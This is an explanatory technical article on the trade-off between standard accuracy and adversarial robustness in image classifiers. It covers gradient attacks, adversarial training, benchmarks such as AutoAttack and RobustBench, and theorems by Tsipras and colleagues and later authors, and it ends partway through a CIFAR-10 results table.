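# The trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness in object recognition and other vision tasks

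## What do accuracy and adversarial robustness mean, and how are they measured?

In machine learning, the trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness is best known from computer vision, where image classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their input usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that for some tasks no amount of data removes this loss of accuracy. Other researchers attribute it to limited data, network size or training methods. Choosing between these explanations requires careful definitions, because robustness is much harder to measure than accuracy.

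### Image classification and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most robustness experiments use one of three public collections of labelled pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as deer and trucks) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which are functions with adjustable numbers called weights, sometimes many millions of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. The network's standard accuracy, which many papers call clean accuracy, is the share of pictures held back from training that it labels correctly.

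In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too slight for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. They found such changes by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also cause a second network, trained on different pictures, to misclassify the picture. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced one for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by changing each pixel value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

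Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why such small changes are enough starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An adversary who may change every value by ε adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. This raises the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the sum rises by about 96m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and would typically move the sum by less than 2m if the weights were all about equally large. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build them from nearly linear parts, because such parts are easier to train, and that the networks therefore share the weakness.

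### Standard risk, adversarial risk and the perturbation limit

A threat model states what the adversary knows and which changes the adversary may make. Research on the trade-off mostly assumes a "white-box" adversary, who knows the whole network including its weights, and who may add to a picture x any perturbation δ whose size stays within a perturbation limit ε. Two measures of size are common:

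- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

Image files usually store the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets the adversary raise or lower each intensity by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other value in the picture can change by as much at the same time. An ℓ2 limit instead applies to all the changes combined. With ε = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture, the adversary could change a single value by half its range, or change all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each.

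With the limit fixed, two averages describe a classifier f. In both, E stands for the average over the pictures x and labels y that the classifier will meet, and L is the loss:

standard risk = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

adversarial risk = E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum runs over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the loss L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, standard risk is one minus standard accuracy, and adversarial risk is one minus robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst permitted change.

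Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the adversary may leave the image unchanged (δ = 0). A trade-off exists when lowering the adversarial risk raises the standard risk. Showing this requires comparing at least two classifiers, so a gap between the standard and robust accuracy of a single network is not evidence of a trade-off.

### How a gradient attack works

Finding the worst δ is a search problem, and the usual tool is the gradient. During training, the gradient shows for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The same calculation works for pixels: hold the weights fixed, and the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this information once:

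x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The method moves every input value by the full ε in the harmful direction. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. For a deep network it is a rough guess, because the gradient may change away from x. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that the method is designed for speed, not to find the best perturbation. When Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, used it to push ImageNet pictures towards one particular wrong class, it succeeded in fewer than 3% of cases. An iterative version with ten smaller steps worked well on all 18 networks they tested.

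Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard iterative attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both training and testing. For an ℓ∞ limit it runs as follows:

1. Start from the picture plus a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values at the current point.
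3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any value that has drifted more than ε from the original, or out of the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The choice of attack changes the score. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks labelled 56.1% of pictures correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. For each picture, the runs ended at many different perturbations but with nearly the same loss, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

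### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the standard risk on the training pictures. Adversarial training minimises the adversarial risk instead, which puts a maximisation inside a minimisation. With θ for the weights, the objective is

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], where the maximum again runs over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation is an attack on the network, and the outer minimisation is training. For each small batch of pictures, the computer runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. Danskin's theorem justifies this adjustment for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial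 loss still fell steadily. With seven attack steps, each update takes about eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training. The adversarially trained one reached 87.3%, along with the 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

Adding random noise to training images is a poor substitute for the inner maximisation. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel lowered this error rate only to 86.2%, whereas adversarial training lowered it to 17.9%.

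### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but an image that withstands one attack might still be vulnerable to a better one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Published robust accuracies are therefore nearly always upper bounds. Certification methods provide lower bounds, but these are often far below the true robust accuracy.

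A weak attack can give an upper bound far above a defence's true robust accuracy. The most common cause is gradient masking, where harmful perturbations still exist but the gradient no longer points towards them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a network that kept 79.67% accuracy under a version of PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. Its output scores were so large that the gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the network's decisions. Under a stronger set of attacks, the same network's robust accuracy was 40.22%.

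Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack. The first is PGD with a step size that halves automatically when progress stalls. The second is the same algorithm with a different loss, a ratio of score differences that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients, so gradient masking cannot block it. An image counts as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The settings are fixed, so a defence's inventors cannot weaken the test by tuning the attacks poorly.

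Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for the network that inspired it, but many later defences were far weaker than reported. This matters for any study of the trade-off that relies on robust accuracies from before 2020, because a defence that did not seem to reduce standard accuracy may have added very little robustness.

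RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to submitted models, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier work, which chose them so that an image's true label should stay the same. They exclude models that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation each time they classify, because these features tend to defeat standard attacks without adding much real robustness. The software also raises a warning when Square Attack finds noticeably more errors than the gradient attacks did. One model that triggered the warning had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under Square Attack with thirty restarts. An ordinary network on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 has a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy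 of 0.00%.

The benchmark remains the usual reference in 2026, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to scoring models at a single limit. They prefer the whole robustness–perturbation curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε and starts from standard accuracy at ε = 0. Two models' curves can cross, so their ranking can change with ε. When they varied ε beyond the leaderboard's own value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that leaderboard entries differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic images, so the gap between two entries does not isolate the effect of the training method.

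In the literature on the trade-off, "robustness" means resistance to the worst small perturbation within a stated limit. It does not cover resistance to blur, sensor noise, fog or snow, which researchers call common corruptions. RobustBench ranks models on these separately. The test for them averages accuracy over types and strengths of corruption, with no adversary choosing the worst case, and the changes are usually easy to see.

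### The best possible predictor, and regression

Showing that a trade-off is unavoidable requires a benchmark that does not depend on any particular network. For standard accuracy, that benchmark is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable label for each picture and so has the lowest possible standard error for a given distribution of pictures and labels. If 70% of the pictures that look exactly like a certain thumbnail show a cat and 30% show a dog, it answers "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time, and no classifier can do better. The definition does not refer to nearby pictures, so a Bayes-optimal classifier may or may not be robust.

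Regression models estimate a quantity, such as the distance in metres to the surface behind each pixel, instead of choosing a class. The two risk formulas still apply if L measures numerical error, usually as the squared error (f(x) − y)². With that loss, the predictor with the lowest standard risk returns the average of the true values for a given input. Any perturbation that moves a prediction further from the true value increases the error, whereas in classification a perturbation does harm only if it changes the label. Because a share of correct answers makes little sense for regression, studies compare standard risk with adversarial risk.

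### Three claims about the trade-off

The claim that robustness reduces accuracy can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

People who describe a trade-off may mean that among networks with ordinary training, the more accurate ones are more fragile. This can be tested by measuring how large a perturbation it takes to fool each of many such networks, as Su and colleagues did for 18 ImageNet networks. They fitted a line to six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. Along that line, halving the classification error went with a fall of about 0.02 in the ℓ∞ distortion an attack needed. That fall is roughly 60% of the distortion needed to fool AlexNet, the oldest network. But the networks also differed in design, which Su and colleagues found mattered more to robustness than size. A correlation of this kind cannot show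 that accuracy itself causes the fragility, and it is little evidence of how robust training would affect any of these networks.

A second meaning of the trade-off is that adversarial training lowers the standard accuracy of a given network. Testing this requires comparing networks that have the same architecture and data and differ only in training method. Papers on robust models often leave out the ordinary network needed as a baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplied baselines for 184 of 186 RobustBench models, using a published accuracy for the same architecture in 90 cases and for a close relative in the other 94. Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary classifier of any design gives a larger gap, but part of that gap comes from the robust model's weaker architecture. A loss in a matched comparison establishes a trade-off in practice, meaning that the networks current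 training produces lose standard accuracy as they gain robustness.

The strongest claim is that no predictor can achieve both the best standard performance and the best robust performance, even with unlimited data. This trade-off in principle depends on the data distribution and the perturbation limit, not on the network or training method. Proving it requires a mathematical argument about a known distribution, which Tsipras and colleagues gave for an artificial one. Experiments with trained networks cannot prove it, because training may have missed a better predictor. Finding a single predictor with both properties would disprove the claim for that predictor's task. Nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs, so for real images researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how far apart images of different classes are compared with ε.

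## What did Tsipras and colleagues prove?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off exists in principle for one artificial two-class task. In that task, a classifier that is almost always right on unaltered examples is almost always wrong once an adversary can make small changes, however much data it was trained on. They also proved that, for one family of linear classifiers, ordinary training produces a fragile rule, while adversarial training produces a robust rule that makes more mistakes on unaltered examples.

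### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example consists of a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers called features, which take the place of pixel values. Given the label, the features are independent of one another:

- The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y with probability 1 − p.
- The other d features, x₂, x₃ and so on, each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. They are weak because η is small.

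Suppose that p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time, because its mean is 0.03 from zero and its noise has a standard deviation of 1.

The weak features are much more useful together. Their average still has mean 0.03y, but the independent noise mostly cancels out, which reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches y about 99.9% of the time.

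An adversary who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. These changes all have the same sign, so averaging does not cancel them as it cancels noise. The average now has mean −0.03y, and its sign matches y about 0.1% of the time. The adversary can reduce the strong feature, x₁, only from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

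Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature and the weak ones non-robust features. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict the label, but a permitted perturbation can reverse its relation to the label. When there are more non-robust features, a smaller perturbation can be enough to reverse them. Averaging reaches 99.9% accuracy when η is 3/√d, so with a million weak features η could be 0.003 and the adversary would need only ε = 0.006.

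### The bound on robust accuracy

The averaging rule is one fragile classifier, and a cleverer combination of the features might have avoided the problem. Theorem 2.1 rules this out. If a classifier of any kind has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task, and the ℓ∞ limit ε is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%. As standard accuracy approaches 100%, robust accuracy falls to zero. The bound is lower when the strong feature is less reliable. The first version of the paper used p = 0.7, which gives a factor of 7/3, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy would have a robust accuracy of at most 2.3%.

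The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ alone. This gives the weak features the same distribution they would have under the opposite label. An attacked example with label +1 and a correct strong feature is therefore statistically identical to an unaltered example with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. No classifier can distinguish the two cases, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

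To turn this into a bound, let p₊₋ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when x₁ is positive and the weak features come from the distribution for label −1. Define p₊₊, p₋₊ and p₋₋ in the same way, with the first sign always referring to x₁ and the second to the weak features. Then set

a = (1 − p₊₊) + p₋₋

b = (1 − p₋₊) + p₊₋

On unaltered examples, a/2 is the classifier's error rate when the strong feature is right, and b/2 is its error rate when the strong feature is wrong. The strong feature is right with probability p, so

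standard error = ½ [ pa + (1 − p)b ]

The attack swaps the two cases and turns errors into correct answers. When the strong feature is right, the classifier now responds as it would to an unaltered example of the opposite class with a wrong strong feature. It used to get those wrong at the rate b/2, and that same answer is now the correct one. When the strong feature is wrong, the rate is a/2 by the same reasoning. Therefore

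accuracy under attack = ½ [ pb + (1 − p)a ]

A classifier can gain accuracy under attack only by making errors on unaltered examples. Raising b by one unit adds (1 − p)/2 to the standard error and p/2 to the accuracy under attack, a gain of p/(1 − p) per unit of standard error. Raising a by one unit adds p/2 to the standard error and (1 − p)/2 to the accuracy under attack, a smaller gain of (1 − p)/p per unit of standard error, since p is above one half. If the total standard error is at most δ, the accuracy under attack is therefore at most δ · p/(1 − p). A stronger attack can only lower that accuracy.

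Tsipras and colleagues note that the bound is tight at δ = 1 − p. It then equals p, and the classifier that uses only the strong feature has exactly that robust accuracy. In the worked example the bound is also close to the truth elsewhere, as these calculations for four rules show:

| Rule (p = 0.95, d = 10,000, η = 0.03) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 | Theorem's upper bound |
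|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal combination of all features | 99.95% | 0.58% | 1.01% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 2.56% |
| Strong feature on a random fifth of examples, average on the rest | 98.89% | 19.11% | 21.05% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

No classifier can have a robust accuracy above 95% here. If its standard accuracy is above 95%, the theorem shows that its robust accuracy is below 95%. Otherwise, its robust accuracy is at most 95% because it cannot exceed its standard accuracy. Achieving the best robust accuracy therefore requires giving up about five percentage points of standard accuracy. The argument does not depend on training data, so it applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

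### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on p being below 1. If the strong feature always matched the label, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy using it alone, with or without the adversary, and the factor p/(1 − p) would be infinite.

For the same reason, the examples must contain no other robust information about the label. Suppose each example had three independent strong features, each right 95% of the time. A majority vote among them would be right 99.3% of the time, and an adversary with ε = 0.06 could not change it. Robustness would then reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point instead of five. The theorem therefore applies to photographs only if their robust patterns do not fully determine the label, and it does not establish whether that is true of real images.

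Without the condition that ε be at least 2η, the trade-off can nearly vanish. Take p = 0.95 and d = 10,000 again, but let η = 0.1 and ε = 0.12. The adversary can still erase all the information in the weak features by shifting their means to zero, so no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy. But it can no longer make the weak features look like those of the opposite class. Consider a classifier that follows the strong feature unless the average of the weak ones has the opposite sign and is larger than 0.06 in size. Unaltered examples with a wrong strong feature nearly always cross that threshold, since their average lies near 0.1 on the correct side. Attacked examples with a correct strong feature almost never do, because the adversary can push their average only to about 0.02 on the wrong side. The classifier's standard accuracy is almost exactly 100% and its robust accuracy is 95%,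 both within a tiny fraction of a point of the best possible.

If the adversary's limit is much smaller, the averaging rule is the better choice. In the original example, with η = 0.03, an adversary limited to ε = 0.01 lowers the rule's accuracy only to 97.7%, still higher than the strong feature's 95%.

Which features count as robust depends on the threat model, including the choice of norm, as much as on the data. Reversing all 10,000 weak features in the original example means changing each by 0.06, a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6. Reversing the strong feature takes an ℓ2 length of just over 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the ℓ2 distance from an example to a linear classifier's decision boundary as the size of the score divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights. For the averaging rule this distance is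 typically 3. An adversary with an ℓ2 limit of 1.1 could therefore fool the strong-feature rule on every example, while the averaging rule would keep 97.1% accuracy.

The proof requires that the adversary can turn the weak features of one class into those of the other, and that the weak features are independent of the strong one given the label. It assumes a normal distribution only for convenience.

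### Why ordinary training picks the fragile rule

Theorem 2.1 describes which classifiers can exist. To find out which of them training will produce, Tsipras and colleagues analysed the soft-margin support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training linear classifiers. An SVM computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and predicts the label from its sign. The hinge loss for an example with label y, max(0, 1 − ys), is zero only if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Training minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a penalty set so that the weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1.

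Theorem 2.2 applies when η is at least 4/√d, which is 0.04 with 10,000 weak features, and the proof also assumes that p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training then produces an SVM with more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy when ε ≥ 2η. Adversarial training produces an SVM whose standard and robust accuracy both equal p when ε is below 1.

The proof for ordinary training first uses symmetry to show that the best solution gives all the weak features equal weight. These features have the same distribution, so swapping the weights of any two leaves the loss unchanged. If those weights differed, averaging the original and swapped solutions would lower the penalty without raising the hinge loss, which is convex. With equal weights, the weak features act as a single feature z, their sum divided by √d, which has mean 4y and variance 1 when η = 4/√d.

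The SVM must still divide its weight between x₁ and z. If it used x₁ alone with p = 0.95, the score would be −y instead of y on 5% of examples. Each of these would have a hinge loss of 2, so the average loss would be 0.1. If it used z alone, the average loss would be below 0.0004. The proof shows that any solution whose weight on z is below 1/√2 does worse than using z alone. Since the squared weights add up to 1, z must have at least as much weight as x₁. On more than 99% of examples, z is large enough to determine the prediction whatever the value of x₁. An adversary who reverses the weak features changes the mean of z from 4y to −4y, so the classifier is then wrong on more than 99% of examples.

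In adversarial training, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the score on the correct side by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The hinge loss becomes

max(0, 1 − ys + ε‖w‖₁)

If a weak feature gets a positive weight w, its signal lowers the quantity after the comma by ηw on average, and the adversary's perturbation raises it by εw. The net effect is (ε − η)w, which is positive when ε ≥ 2η. The feature's noise can only raise the expected loss further, and the penalty on squared weights also grows, so the best weight for a weak feature is zero and all the weight goes to the strong feature. (The printed proof gives the average effect as 2η − ε, but the corrected calculation supports the same conclusion.)

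The same calculation gives a zero weight whenever ε exceeds η. In the case above with η = 0.1 and ε = 0.12, an adversarially trained SVM would ignore the weak features and have a standard accuracy of 95%, even though another classifier reaches nearly 100% with the same robust accuracy. The drop in accuracy in that case comes from the training objective, not from the data distribution. Theorem 2.2 concerns ε ≥ 2η, where the data distribution also causes the drop, so no training method could avoid it.

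Tsipras and colleagues chose the SVM for mathematical convenience and expect the argument to apply to similar methods such as logistic regression. The argument also suggests why one adversarial example often fools several networks, as Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013. Classifiers trained separately on samples from this distribution would all rely on the same weak features, so a perturbation that reverses those features would fool all of them.

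Theorem 2.2 describes the minimum of the adversarial loss and assumes that training reaches it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* examines that assumption for a wider family of distributions, in which the features are independent and symmetric but need not be normal. It treats training as a game between a linear classifier and an adversary. The game has a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing its choice alone, and in every such equilibrium the classifier gives the non-robust features zero weight, as in Theorem 2.2. But if the two sides take turns playing their best response to the other's last move, training may never converge, even in this simple setting.

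### Fives and sevens

To check whether this mechanism occurs outside the artificial task, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. Each classifier had one weight for each of the 784 pixels. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, much larger than the usual limits for colour photographs.

Tsipras and colleagues measured how useful a pixel is by its correlation with the label, |E[yxᵢ]|. If fives and sevens are equally common, this is half the difference between the pixel's average brightness in the two digits. A weak feature in the artificial task has a correlation of η, so the calculation for the SVM suggests that a pixel should help a robust classifier only if its correlation is at least about ε.

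The trained weights followed this pattern. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels with very little correlation with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a certain threshold. The absolute weights summed to 41.08 for the ordinary classifier and 13.69 for the robust one. With ε = 0.2, an adversary could therefore shift the ordinary classifier's score by about 8.2 and the robust classifier's by about 2.7, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values.

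On the training images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. The published test figures for the robust classifier, 70.05% standard accuracy and 74.65% robust accuracy, cannot both be right, because robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. In the same table, 13.69 appears both as a sum of weights and as an accuracy, which may be a coincidence or a second error. The pattern of the weights is therefore better evidence than the exact accuracies.

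In another test, they ranked pixels by their correlation with the label and trained classifiers on only the most correlated ones, without adversarial training. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. With few enough pixels, the ordinary classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. This supports the proposed mechanism more directly than comparing two training methods does, because only the choice of features changed.

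Some of the weakly correlated pixels may carry no real information. Tsipras and colleagues point out that the numbers of heads and tails in N tosses of a fair coin typically differ by around √N, and a finite set of images can produce similar accidental correlations between pixels and labels. An ordinary classifier uses these too. Removing them would not reduce accuracy on new images, so only the genuine weak correlations can produce the kind of loss the theorem describes. The training accuracies cannot distinguish the two kinds of correlation. The experiment is also limited to two digits and a linear classifier, for which single pixels are natural features. A deep network can combine pixels into much more complicated patterns, and the evidence for such networks is of a different kind.

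### Earlier and later theorems

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard had already shown, in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), that a task itself can limit robustness. They derived upper bounds on the robustness of linear and quadratic classifiers. The bounds depend on how distinguishable the two classes are, by a measure suited to each family of classifiers. When this measure is low, no classifier in the family is robust, even if some are accurate. They also proved that robustness to random noise differs clearly from robustness to adversarial perturbations.

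Fawzi and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples arise because classifiers are not flexible enough for the difficulty of the task. If so, a more flexible classifier might be both accurate and robust. On the distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' Theorem 2.1, however, flexibility does not help, because the bound covers every function from features to labels.

Other theorems from 2018 also limit robustness without showing a conflict with accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues, who showed that in one task, even a small standard error means that most examples lie close to a misclassified point. A classifier with perfect standard accuracy on that task would also be perfectly robust, so improving one would help the other. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved limits that apply to every classifier under certain assumptions about how the data are generated. Tsipras and colleagues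 object that such limits do not distinguish ordinary from adversarial training, so they cannot explain why adversarial training improves robustness as much as it does.

An October 2026 theorem identifies more exactly when a conflict arises, for a different kind of distribution and an ℓ2 adversary. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Given labelled examples from a new two-class task and one unlabelled example, the network predicts the missing label without changing its weights. The features in each class follow a normal distribution, with means μ and −μ for the two classes and the same covariance for both.

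The theorem covers networks with enough layers, trained on unlimited tasks with unlimited examples in each, and an adversary whose perturbation limit is smaller than the length of μ. The result depends on a number r, which for independent features is the number of different variances among the features whose mean is not zero. Kumano proved that adversarial training does not reduce standard accuracy if the perturbation limit is zero or r = 1. If the limit is above zero and r is 2 or more, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by a fixed amount, and more data cannot remove this loss. In exactly the same cases, ordinary training leaves the network less robust than the best possible classifier.

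The trade-off arises when the most accurate and most robust classifiers give the features different relative weights. For independent features with means μᵢ and variances λᵢ, the most accurate classifier gives each feature the weight μᵢ/λᵢ, so it relies heavily on features with little noise, even if their means are small. The most robust classifier uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the perturbation limit. If all the variances are equal, τ shrinks every weight by the same factor and no decision changes. If they differ, τ shrinks the weights of the low-noise features by the largest factor, and the two classifiers disagree on some examples.

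A task with two features illustrates the formulas. One feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. They are equally informative because each mean is two standard deviations from zero. The most accurate rule weights the second feature five times as heavily as the first and is right 99.8% of the time, but an adversary with an ℓ2 limit of 1.07 reduces its accuracy to 15%. The most robust rule for that limit gives the second feature only about 0.4 times the weight of the first. Its standard accuracy is 98.4% and its robust accuracy is 84.2%. Like the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the second feature is informative, but a small change can reverse it.

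Under Kumano's theorem, accuracy and robustness conflict only if some features are noisier than others, so that the low-noise ones are more useful to an accurate classifier than to a robust one. Weak features alone are not enough. The d normal features in the 2018 model all have variance 1, so without the strong feature, r would be 1 and adversarial training would not reduce accuracy.

Kumano also trained small, ordinary transformers to classify photographs into two classes. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered average standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, about as much as results varied between repeated runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. Photographs do not follow the distribution assumed in the theorem, so these results are consistent with the theorem but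 do not test it.

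## How much accuracy do robust object-recognition networks lose?

An adversarially trained image classifier typically has a standard accuracy 4 to 14 percentage points lower than an ordinary network of the same architecture, depending on the benchmark. This loss grows with the perturbation limit and nearly disappears when the limit is small enough. The loss has shrunk since 2018, but published figures still vary widely because researchers compare robust networks with different ordinary networks.

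### Accuracy and fragility in ordinary networks

Su and colleagues chose 18 ordinary ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017, with standard accuracies from 41.5% to 82.7%. They attacked each network on the same 1,000 randomly chosen images, leaving out those it already misclassified. For each remaining image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network assign it to a randomly chosen wrong class.

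The line they fitted to six of these networks was

ℓ∞ distortion = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(classification error)

For AlexNet, which misclassified 43.1% of images, the line gives a distortion of 0.038, or nearly ten of the 255 steps in a pixel's range. For NASNet, the most accurate network, it gives 0.011, or about three steps. The trend was similar on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so it did not arise from testing each network on different images.

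Other networks in the same study fit the pattern less well. One small MobileNet was about as accurate as AlexNet (59.1% against 56.9%) but among the easiest to fool. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were generally more accurate and also slightly more robust to ℓ∞ perturbations.

The formula cannot hold for later networks. Extended beyond NASNet, it gives a distortion of zero at a standard accuracy of about 88% and negative distortions above that, which are impossible. By 2020 the best published ImageNet accuracy was 90.2%, according to figures that Bunzel collected.

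The looser claim, that more accurate networks tend to be more fragile, has mixed support. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Rozsa and colleagues tested eight ImageNet networks with three attacks and found that the more accurate ones were generally more robust. Several of the eight, including AlexNet and the two VGG networks, were also in Su and colleagues' study, so the two studies probably disagree largely because they used different attacks and measures. Four ordinary networks in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) show no clear relation between accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, DenseNet-161 had both the highest standard accuracy (83.3%) and the highest accuracy under attack (57.5%). VGG-16 came second in standard accuracy (82.5%) and last under attack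 (41.4%).

A comparison of newer architectures does not settle the question because it used a different kind of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks' success rate was about 13 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and about 3 points lower for each tenfold increase in data. The attacks were visible changes, such as geometric masks, noise and changes of artistic style. They had no size limit and did not use the network's gradients.

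### How the loss grows with the perturbation limit

Tsipras and colleagues trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 several times, using either unaltered images or PGD examples at one of three ℓ∞ limits. They also trained on batches that were half unaltered and half adversarial images, to test whether accuracy fell only because the network never saw unaltered images during training. Each cell below gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy at the limit in that row.

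| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Half-and-half batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% / 0.99% | 89.64% / 69.92% | 90.13% / 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% / 0.08% | 86.54% / 57.79% | 88.27% / 55.60% |
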